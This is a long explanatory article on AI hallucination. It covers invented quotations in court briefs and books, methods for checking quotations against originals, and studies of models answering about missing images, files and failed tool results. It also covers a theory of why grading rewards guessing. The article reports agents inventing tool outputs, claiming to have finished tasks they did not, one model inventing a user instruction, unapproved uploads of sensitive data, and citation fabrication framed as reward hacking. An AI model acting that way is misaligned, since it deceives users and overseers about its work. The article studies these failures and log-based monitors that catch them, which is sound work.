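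Other phrases in the brief, such as "must have considered" and "may exist", appear nowhere in that opinion. The brief also cited page 296 of another decision, which ends on page 295. The court still found Renfer's legal contentions valid. The brief's account of the law was therefore about right, whether that came from the model or from Renfer's instructions to it, but the brief misstated what particular judges had written.

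In a second ruling from the same month, *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama found four false quotations in a brief about disability and medical leave. All four cited real cases, but the judge searched for the quoted words in those cases and in other authorities and found none of them. One quotation was only three words long and described certain questions as "classic jury issues".

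The lawyer, H. Gregory Harp, denied that AI had written any of the brief. The judge ordered him to hand over his ChatGPT history, and three days later Harp deleted the account. The judge therefore inferred that ChatGPT had generated the quotations. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on Harp's conduct, because a lawyer could also have invented the quotations. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) lists the penalties, which included a six-month suspension from practice and were severe mostly because Harp had destroyed evidence.

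Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 1,522 at the end of that month. The latest figure is 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November.

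False quotations have their own category in the database. Of the 50 newest entries in the copy from the end of May, 14 list a false quotation, and four of those, including *Miller*, list no other kind of error. That share probably understates the problem, because the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits false quotations that nobody checked, and these are easier to miss than nonexistent cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

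The total keeps growing, but the number of new cases per quarter has fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert wrote, about halfway through it. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases "all things considered". Some recent decisions may still be missing from the count, and part of the decline could be due to a shift towards errors that courts don't notice.

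### Why exact wording is harder than gist

A model that has learned a speaker's opinion can still misquote the speaker, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways. If a sentence has ten places where any of three wordings would do, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions with roughly the same meaning. Any of them would get the gist right, but a model with no information about the speaker's wording has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of producing the actual sentence.

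A model that has learned most of a quotation's wording may still be unlikely to reproduce it exactly. If it gives the speaker's actual token a probability of 90% at every step, the chance of getting a 20-token quotation entirely right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per token, the chance is 82% for 20 tokens and 61% for 50. Always choosing the most likely token avoids some of these errors, but where the speaker chose an unusual word, the model substitutes a more common one.

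Training makes this imbalance worse. Articles, reviews and interviews may describe a person's opinion hundreds of times in different words, while a particular sentence from a blog or a court opinion may appear once or twice. Models can often reproduce famous lines because people repeat them word for word. A user who tests a model on a famous speech may therefore trust its memory of other texts too much.

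Having the source in the context prevents invented quotations only if the model copies from it. A model asked to summarise, explain or polish a text has to reword it, and may reword the quotations too.

A fabricated quotation can also get the gist wrong. McIntyre felt that the altered quotation still represented him, but Barrett did not. A model that lacks the source fills in what someone in that field would typically think, which is least reliable for people with unusual opinions, who are often the ones worth quoting.

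### Why quotation marks mislead readers and editors

Readers take quotation marks as a sign that the writer looked at the source, and a page number strengthens that impression. The sign is fairly reliable when the writer is a person, because someone who hasn't seen the source finds it easier and less risky to paraphrase. It is less reliable when the writer is a language model, which can produce a quotation as easily as a paraphrase.

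Each person who handles the text may then assume that someone earlier checked the quotations. Edwards's co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error, but his name was on the article. When Orland wrote about Rosenbaum's book that May, he said that fact-checkers are used to assuming that writers copy direct quotations word for word.

*The Future of Truth* went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that early hallucinations were easy to find because they came with false document identifiers or links that didn't open, but the ones that "read cleanly" survived.

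This is what one would expect from editing for sense and style. An editor asks whether a quotation is clear, suits the speaker and supports the point. A model generates quotations to meet those criteria, so a false one may pass more easily than a real one, because real people ramble, change the subject and qualify what they say. An editor who questions awkward wording will tend to question genuine quotations, and a fifth round of the same reading adds little to the fourth. Going back to the sources tests whether the speaker said the words. Wired published an excerpt from the book two days after its release, and its editors later stated that their fact-checkers had verified every quotation in the excerpt.

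The person quoted is often the first to notice. Shambaugh recognised at once that the words weren't his, and Swisher could settle her case with a text message. An unnamed or invented researcher can't publicly deny a quotation. Techdirt describes a website that quoted five invented experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. Careless copying occasionally gives readers a clue. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, citations in a 2026 book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin still had "ChatGPT" in their web addresses.

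### Searching the original

The reliable way to check a quotation is to open the original and search for the exact words. A distinctive run of five or six words works best, because a longer search can fail over a line break, an ellipsis or a different style of apostrophe. If the phrase turns up, the reader should compare the whole quotation word by word and read the sentences around it. If it doesn't, searching for shorter pieces may reveal an altered passage. In Renfer's brief, searching the opinion for "was before the agency" finds nothing in the quoted passage, but "limited to the administrative record" finds the real sentence, which includes the word "typically" and is followed by an exception.

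A quotation has to be checked against an original that didn't come from the model. Charlotin records that when the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the invented decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Searching the whole web is also risky, because false quotations spread. Even a search of the quoted person's own website can mislead. Shambaugh reproduced one of the false quotations on his blog to disown it, so a search of the blog now finds those words under his name, and only the surrounding text shows that he didn't write them.

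A failed search for a quotation doesn't always mean that the speaker never said it. Broussard's words would not turn up in her book, because she said them on the radio. Web pages also change, and one reader of Shambaugh's blog wondered whether he had edited the post after Ars quoted it. He hadn't, but an archived copy from the time a page was quoted is usually better evidence than the current version.

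The method has more trouble with some kinds of source:

- A translated quotation has no exact match in the original language. If a published translation exists, the reader can search that. Otherwise someone who knows both languages has to find the passage and judge whether the translation is fair, so a small alteration is hard to tell from a translator's choice.
- For speech, the original is the recording. Transcripts leave out hesitations and sometimes mishear words, so a near match may be the transcriber's fault. If there is no recording, the remaining option is to ask the speaker, as Rosenbaum did with Swisher for the corrected edition. That confirms what the speaker accepts now, which may differ from what they said.
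- A paywalled article or book may offer only a preview or a limited search. Finding the phrase there is useful, but its absence means little unless the search covers the full text. A library copy usually solves this.

A program can search for the exact words of hundreds of quotations at a time, if it has access to the originals. A site that blocks AI agents, like Shambaugh's, may also block an automated checker, in which case a person has to open the page.

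## Answers about missing files, images and tool results

Outsiders can't tell whether the model behind Ars Technica's false quotations ever had the blog post. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers remove the source themselves. If a model then describes the document, gives a value from the chart or reports what a tool returned, the detail can't have come from the source. The researchers can also count how often the model responds that something is missing.

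### How an upload fails silently

When a user attaches a file, the application usually converts it to text with a program called an extractor, then puts the text in the model's context with the question. If the extractor crashes, the user may see an error. But the extractor can also finish normally and produce little or no text. A scanned contract is a set of pictures, for example, so an extractor that looks only for text may return an empty string and report success. The application may also truncate a long document to fit the context.

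Text in Office files can be lost in less obvious ways. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, analysed ten widely used text extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each of these files is a ZIP archive of smaller files, and its text may be in the body, a table, a text box, a header or a footnote. The extractors differ in which of these places they read. Li found 12 kinds of place where at least one extractor drops text that a person would see on opening the file. The companies behind chat assistants don't document this extraction step, so users can't look up what a particular assistant leaves out.

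Extractors also change some of what they pass on. In one of Li's examples, a budget spreadsheet stores the number 1,000,000 but uses a standard format that displays it as $1,000. Common extractors ignore the format, so a model that reports a budget of $1,000,000 has read its source correctly, although the user will probably think it made the figure up.

A missing page may be harder for a model to detect than a missing document. *AbsenceBench* gave 14 models both the complete text and a shortened copy, yet the best model averaged only 71 out of 100, and none scored above 40 on code changes. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a model that receives a truncated upload has a harder task, because it has no complete copy to compare it with.

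### Questions about charts that aren't there

OpenAI tests how models respond to missing images using CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. In the GPT-5 system card, its published report on the model's testing, OpenAI gives a failure rate of 87% for o3, its previous leading reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations by removing important content from requests, disabling tools or making them return error codes, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The improvement shows that training can change this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of missing input because the test closely resembles the training.

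Later models did worse on similar tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, splits the missing-image test by how strictly the prompt limits the form of the answer:

| Test (share of responses that failed) | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
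| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks the model cannot complete | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise in the failure rate to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to report that the image is missing. GPT-5.2 gave an answer in the required format instead. Strict formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the failure rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was lenient.

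The effect of format does seem real, though. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, saw something similar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. When they gave it blank or unrelated images, it answered as if the image supported the question 45% of the time, and an instruction to answer directly raised that to 90%. Many programs that call a model require a number or a category in return, and they should probably also accept "no image received" as a valid answer.

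OpenAI estimates that over the same period, the share of deceptive responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Missing images are presumably rare in that traffic, so a model can improve on average while getting worse at handling them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the model rewrite the last reply in real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. It also reports that on health questions, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing.

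Anthropic tests for these hallucinations with two sets of 500 prompts, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Prompts in the first set mention missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of these. Prompts in the second set ask for work that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as a database query. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of these, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a database call and then invented the reply.

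### Right answers without the image

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without the image, so a reader may not notice that the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues also tested how often this happens. They gave five models 4,751 questions about X-rays, microscope slides, documents, photographs and video frames, once with the images and once without. For 2,190 of the questions (46%), at least one model answered correctly without the image.

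That figure overstates how much the models could work out from the questions, because more than half were multiple choice or yes/no. If five models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 70% of the multiple-choice questions and 97% of the yes/no ones. The real models reached only 61% and 86%. On the other 1,935 questions, where a random guess rarely succeeds, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so the test provides little information about that model.

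The images helped much more on some subjects than on others. On a set of difficult medical exam questions, the models averaged 41% without the images and 43% with them. On questions about scanned documents, they averaged 12% without the images and 89% with them. The models were therefore about seven times as likely to answer a document question correctly when they had the image, but a correct answer to one of the medical questions is almost no evidence of whether the model had it.

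Most people who ask a model about an image don't already know the answer, so they can only judge whether it sounds plausible, not whether it is correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a blank image and asked where the colon was most prominent. It answered that the colon was in the upper right quadrant, and a reader could not tell from that answer that the image was blank.

Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour, which researchers call a mirage, to how these models learn. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct answer. Suppose one model makes the best possible use of both question and image, and another makes the best possible use of the question alone. The difference between their average penalties is

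L(question only) − L(question and image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, Q the question, V the image, and H the entropy that remains in the answer once the model has the items after the bar. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds to the question.

Ignoring an image can add very little to a model's training loss. If 90% of the X-rays that come with the question "Is the heart enlarged?" show an enlarged heart, the answer has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so ignoring the X-ray adds at most 0.47 bits of loss per question. If an invoice total could be any of 1,000 equally likely amounts, ignoring the invoice would add about 10 bits. Training therefore pushes the model much more strongly to read invoices than to read those X-rays.

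The training examples also always include the right image, so training never penalises the model for what it says when the image is absent. Further training on ordinary examples raised the small model's rate of unsupported answers on blank and wrong images from 45% to 96%. When the researchers added blank images and taught the model to decline them, it declined every blank image but still answered for 92% of the wrong ones. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate of unsupported answers at 77%. The model seems to learn to decline particular kinds of input, but not to check more generally whether it has the evidence to answer.

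Training on blank and wrong images together worked much better. The full method reduced the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, some of which the researchers trained more than once. It also made the models sometimes decline valid images. The small model did this 3.5% to 25% of the time across four training runs. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower both before and after training.

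### Documents that answer only part of the question

When a document is incomplete, a model can quote what is there and invent the rest, so its answer mixes supported and invented statements. The pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* measures this with three-part questions and material that covers one, two or all three parts. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether this covers their family. One version of the material says that they must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. A model could easily conclude from this that healthcare is free for the whole family.

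Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps by default, but none after one added instruction to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover something. Haiku could therefore tell which parts the material covered. The default result reflects how it used the material without being told to stay within it.

That default is sometimes reasonable, since useful background often makes an answer more helpful, and the study counts such additions as unsupported even when they are true. But the reader can't tell which sentences came from the material, and an outdated figure from the model's memory could harm someone seeking visa advice.

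Even with the instruction, the models sometimes made a subtler error, overstating the material. They turned "Many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no", and presented a test score that most programmes require as the score the applicant needed. Haiku, judging its own answers, found added claims of this general sort in 2% of the covered parts. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, found them in 17%. Sonnet also put the rate of unsupported claims about uncovered parts at 85% before the instruction and 2% after it, so the main result held with either judge.

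The study is small. One person wrote the 30 cases and labelled the answers used to check the judges, and the only other model tested was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The gaps were also fairly clear-cut, since the material either addressed a part of the question or didn't.

Models do much worse when the problem is harder to spot. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) edited documents to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and explicitly offered models the option of refusing. The best refusal accuracy was 73% with single documents and 47% with several. These scores understate how often the models declined, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. Even so, permission to refuse did not solve the problem. GPT-4o missed few of the flawed single documents, but only because it was so cautious that it also refused more than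 60% of the questions it could have answered. These are older models, and the pilot's perfect score with Haiku may be due as much to its easier cases as to progress since then.

### Gaps in an agent's tool results

When an agent writes a request such as "run the tests", software outside the model carries it out and adds the output to the model's context. So a lost tool result is much like a lost upload, except that the user may read only the final summary and never look at that step.

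*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects complaints from users of Anthropic's Claude Code as of early June 2026. Claude Code can send several tool calls at once. If one fails, Claude Code cancels the others and returns empty results or cancellation notices for them. According to the users, Opus 4.8 sometimes filled these gaps with the output it expected, such as that of a successful command, and in one case it also invented an instruction from the user. Some reported that going back to Opus 4.7 solved the problem.

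These reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people file them when something goes wrong. The collection's author also sells a handbook on such failures, and the explanation comes from that author, not Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe related problems in their own models. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, which draws on 886 sessions of internal use. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that about one in 400 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol involved behaviour that a user would strongly object to. OpenAI's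 examples include making up research results, but the rate also covers other such behaviour, including unapproved uploads of sensitive data.

In controlled tests, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made sure that the tool never returned a usable one. In 14% of 688 cases, the model gave a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it, such as a lack of permission.

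The model's honesty depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. When the result had the status "error", the model was honest in all 172 cases. When the status was "ok", it answered dishonestly 3.5% of the time if the data broke off before the value, 8.1% if the result was empty, and 45.3% if a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. The study counts repeating a placeholder or a garbled value as fabrication, so some of these answers would immediately look wrong to a person, but a program that passes them along might not detect the error.

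In another experiment, described in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks involving real files and databases, and made one of the tools fail in 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, depending on the model. When the tool returned only part of the data but reported success, the rate across all four models was 38%. One agent gave "total revenue across all rows" as 32,000, although it had received only half of the rows and the true total was 48,750.

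The two results on truncation are compatible. In the bank example, the cut removed the one value the user wanted, and the model could detect that it was missing. In the revenue example, the remaining rows were complete and plausible, and nothing in them indicated that others were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong total a fabrication, but it is the correct sum of the real figures that remained, and only the claim that these were all the rows is unsupported.

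The agents rarely questioned incomplete or malformed data from tools. In 91% of runs where a tool returned such data, they repeated the call at most once. Preventing them from reasoning in writing before they acted raised the overall rate of false answers from 17% to 26%, so written reasoning seems to help them catch some bad data.

Accurate error messages eliminated false answers in the bank test, but not here. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15% of runs still ended in a false answer. These agents were different models, and they had more opportunities to go wrong because they had several steps to complete and other places to look.

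Some commercial services fail silently even without a fault. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a job-search service that accepts terms such as "full_time" but not "internship". When it receives a term it doesn't accept, it returns no rows and a success code. An agent that then tells the user there are no internships has reported the tool's output faithfully, but the answer may be false.

### Error messages, records and logs

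The most direct remedy is for the software to check for silent failures, such as empty extracted text, a missing required field or a placeholder value, and pass the model an error instead. The bank test suggests that this would help a great deal. *SilentProbe* also suggests that such checks help. It found that 33 of 48 failures were silent when services listed their accepted terms only in prose, but none of 112 were silent when the lists were in a form that software could check.

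An application can also require the model to state whether it got what it needed. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14% to under 1%. When they told the model to verify the result but gave it no way to report failure, the rate fell only to 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. A program can read the status line and stop an answer marked as failed. Every tool result in the test was unusable, though, so the figures don't show how often the model would mark a good one as failed.

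This approach relies on the model noticing the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, the agents gave false answers less often after most errors that the tools reported. The instruction didn't help with truncated data, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

The application could record what the model received without relying on the model. It could list each file's name, page count and amount of extracted text with the answer. In the login example, the developer would have seen "files received: none" above the review. For a spreadsheet, the application could compare the number of rows in the file with the number it passed to the model, which would expose the revenue error before anyone checked the sum.

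For agents, the equivalent is a log of every tool call and its output. The software that runs the agent has to write this log, since a model that invents a test result can also invent the output that supports it. Another program can compare the agent's report with the log. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the main values from an answer and sends it back for revision if none of them appears in any tool output. It also recalculates sums and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. A second, stronger model monitors the run and suggests corrections after an error.

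With this monitor, false answers fell from 17% to 11% of runs, and correct ones rose from 46% to 56%. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. Looking values up in the log is more reliable because it requires no judgement, but it can't detect data that never arrived. On truncated results, the monitor reduced false answers only from 38% to 32%, because a total calculated from half of the rows matches a log that contains only that half.

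Users without such a monitor can check the important steps themselves. After a cancelled batch in Claude Code, they can run the command again on its own or open the file that the agent says it changed. If the agent claims, for example, that "all tests pass", they can also check how many tests ran, because a run that stops halfway may not have reached the failing test.

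## Why guessing pays in training and in grading

In several of the tests with missing inputs, models could report the missing input when the prompt told them to, but by default they often answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace this behavior to two stages of development. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, and they prove that even a model that does this accurately must make some errors. Developers then compare models on tests that give more points for a guess than for "I don't know". The claim about tests is an argument about incentives, and other researchers have since tested parts of it.

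### Recognising a valid answer

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of recognising a correct answer, which looks easier than writing one. They call it the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide all plausible strings of some kind, such as statements that give a person's birthday, into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. A judge sees one string at a time and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the strings come from the distribution of the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, and half are picked at random from E.

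Any language model can serve as the judge, because it gives each string a probability. It accepts a string if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem connects the judge's mistakes with the errors the same model makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
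- err_iiv is the share of strings that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates strings above the threshold and how often such strings occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. The string appears in the judge's test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The judge can also reject a valid string, which happens when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If such strings are common in the training distribution, a calibrated model must generate strings in this low-probability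 range about as often as they occur in training. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

### A birthday the model never saw

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of a woman who never appeared in its training data. There are 365 possible dates, one valid and 364 wrong. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date. It is right about all the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of its test, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound gives

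err ≥ 2 · ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If the training text always gives a date, this model says "I don't know" every time and the text never does, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors only by abstaining more often than its training text does.

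Pretraining discourages a large δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is far from zero, such scaling would still lower the loss, so training that works well should leave δ small. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

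### Facts that appear once

Real training data contain some birthdays many times, others once, and most not at all. Kalai and colleagues show that if, for example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The rule comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. So many one-off names suggest that the sample covers few of the less famous people, and Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further statements would be about someone new. The model cannot know those people's birthdays. It may well have memorised the 200 it saw once, so the errors the rule predicts are about people missing from the training data.

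The full version of the rule includes corrections for chance:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of one-off facts among N training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With a share of 20% and perfect calibration, it gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. The minimum is lower for one million examples mainly because the proof is cautious, not because the model is better. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the share of one-off facts, so the bound can't be raised much.

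The rule assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern links one person's birthday to another's. It also assumes that there is one way to write each fact, that each question comes up as often as it did in training, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when the text contains errors or there are several ways to state a fact.

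Models can also fail on facts that do follow a pattern. An old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. Those two words are "out of" in both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so the model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues' theory gives it an error rate of at least one half on this pair, however much text it trains on.

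These proofs use only the probability of a complete string, not next-word prediction, so a program that produced whole answers at once would face the same bound if it had learned to match the same text. Kalai and colleagues accept that a particular design can add further errors. One example is probably that one invented detail makes the next more likely.

### A document outside the training data

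One step in the proof applies to the failed upload in the login example. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, training would have produced the same model whatever the true date was, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Likewise, training would have produced the same model if a company's private login module handled sessions on line 17 instead of line 142. If the file isn't in the context either, the model can only guess the line.

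This borrows the reasoning of the proof, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem gives an average error rate over many questions that follow the training distribution, and sets no minimum for a single request. The contents of a security policy are also less arbitrary than a birthday. Many policies require a new session identifier after login, so a model may guess the gist correctly and still invent the wording.

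"The attachment is missing" is a valid answer to a request to review a missing attachment. If the training text always contained that answer in such cases, a calibrated model would give it too, and the theorem would not predict any errors. Real training text probably doesn't always contain it. An archived email thread may keep the discussion of an attachment but lose the attachment itself, so a model sees people quoting documents that are nowhere in the text. This is a guess about the data, but if it is right, a model would learn to treat a missing file as normal and carry on.

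The theorem therefore helps explain why the model can't get the line number right, but not why it names a line instead of asking for the file.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists have concluded that no training could remove hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and the true output, which is given by a computable function. They show that every language model must hallucinate in this sense on some inputs.

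Kalai and colleagues reply that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. Xu and colleagues seem to count "I don't know" as a mismatch wherever a true answer exists. If so, the two claims are compatible, and Xu and colleagues' result is about what models can know. For someone worried about invented line numbers, it makes more sense to count abstention as valid, because admitting that the file is missing doesn't mislead anyone.

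Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, attributes hallucination to how a model combines its knowledge. Karpowicz treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each holding partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. An ideal answer, in this account, has four properties: it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence beyond what they supplied, draws on every relevant part, and is the best answer that the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can achieve all four when they compete over a fact that they all hold.

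Two further proofs show a similar excess of confidence, each under its own conditions. One covers models that combine probabilities, and the other covers a simplified version of the transformer (the design behind most language models). If the proofs apply to real models, they could help explain why a combined answer sounds more certain than it should. But Karpowicz stresses that an answer with excess confidence may still be correct. The auction proof also does not apply well to missing files, because no part of the network holds the file's contents, so the network's parts have no shared fact to compete over.

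Karpowicz cites work by Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. That could help with birthdays, but a private file would still be missing from the data, however much was collected.

### A guess is worth more than a blank

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful, and they could teach it to abstain then. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Even the invented line 142, which has a 0.5% chance of being right, earns 0.005 points on average.

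Under this grading, a model expects a higher score from guessing than from abstaining, however unsure it is, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still the better option when the search fails. A specific guess also does better than an honest but vague answer, since "30 September" may earn the point on a question about a date and "sometime in autumn" can't.

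Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way, including tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and software repair. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. In some of the benchmarks, a language model grades the answers and may occasionally accept a wrong one that sounds right.

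They propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is q then expects

q − (1 − q) · t/(1−t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if q is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which seems to be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

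| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 30% guess | Expected score, 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold to appear in the question so that one model can do well at every setting. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often abstains would do better on some tests, and one that guesses more would do better on others. They also want the change made in the main benchmarks. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but a good score on one is of little benefit to a developer whose model scores badly on everything else.

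### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's results show how much the usual score can leave out. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the company's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

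| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Correct, of those answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model but makes almost three times as many errors. In every 100 questions, it answered 51 more, with two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. The models differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of abstention alone. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the model that makes far more things up.

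### Does the reward cause the guessing?

As Kalai and colleagues note, benchmark scores don't train a model directly. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of later training, uses the same scoring. The model attempts problems with known answers and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores lower than leaving the answer blank.

There is some evidence that training after pretraining makes models fabricate more citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some straight from pretraining and others from later stages of training. A third of the questions concerned well-indexed works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and the rest had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before later training and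 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the models with later training but slightly lowered it in the original three base models. Longer answers explain only part of the increase, because asking for citations led to more fabrication than asking for an equally long answer.

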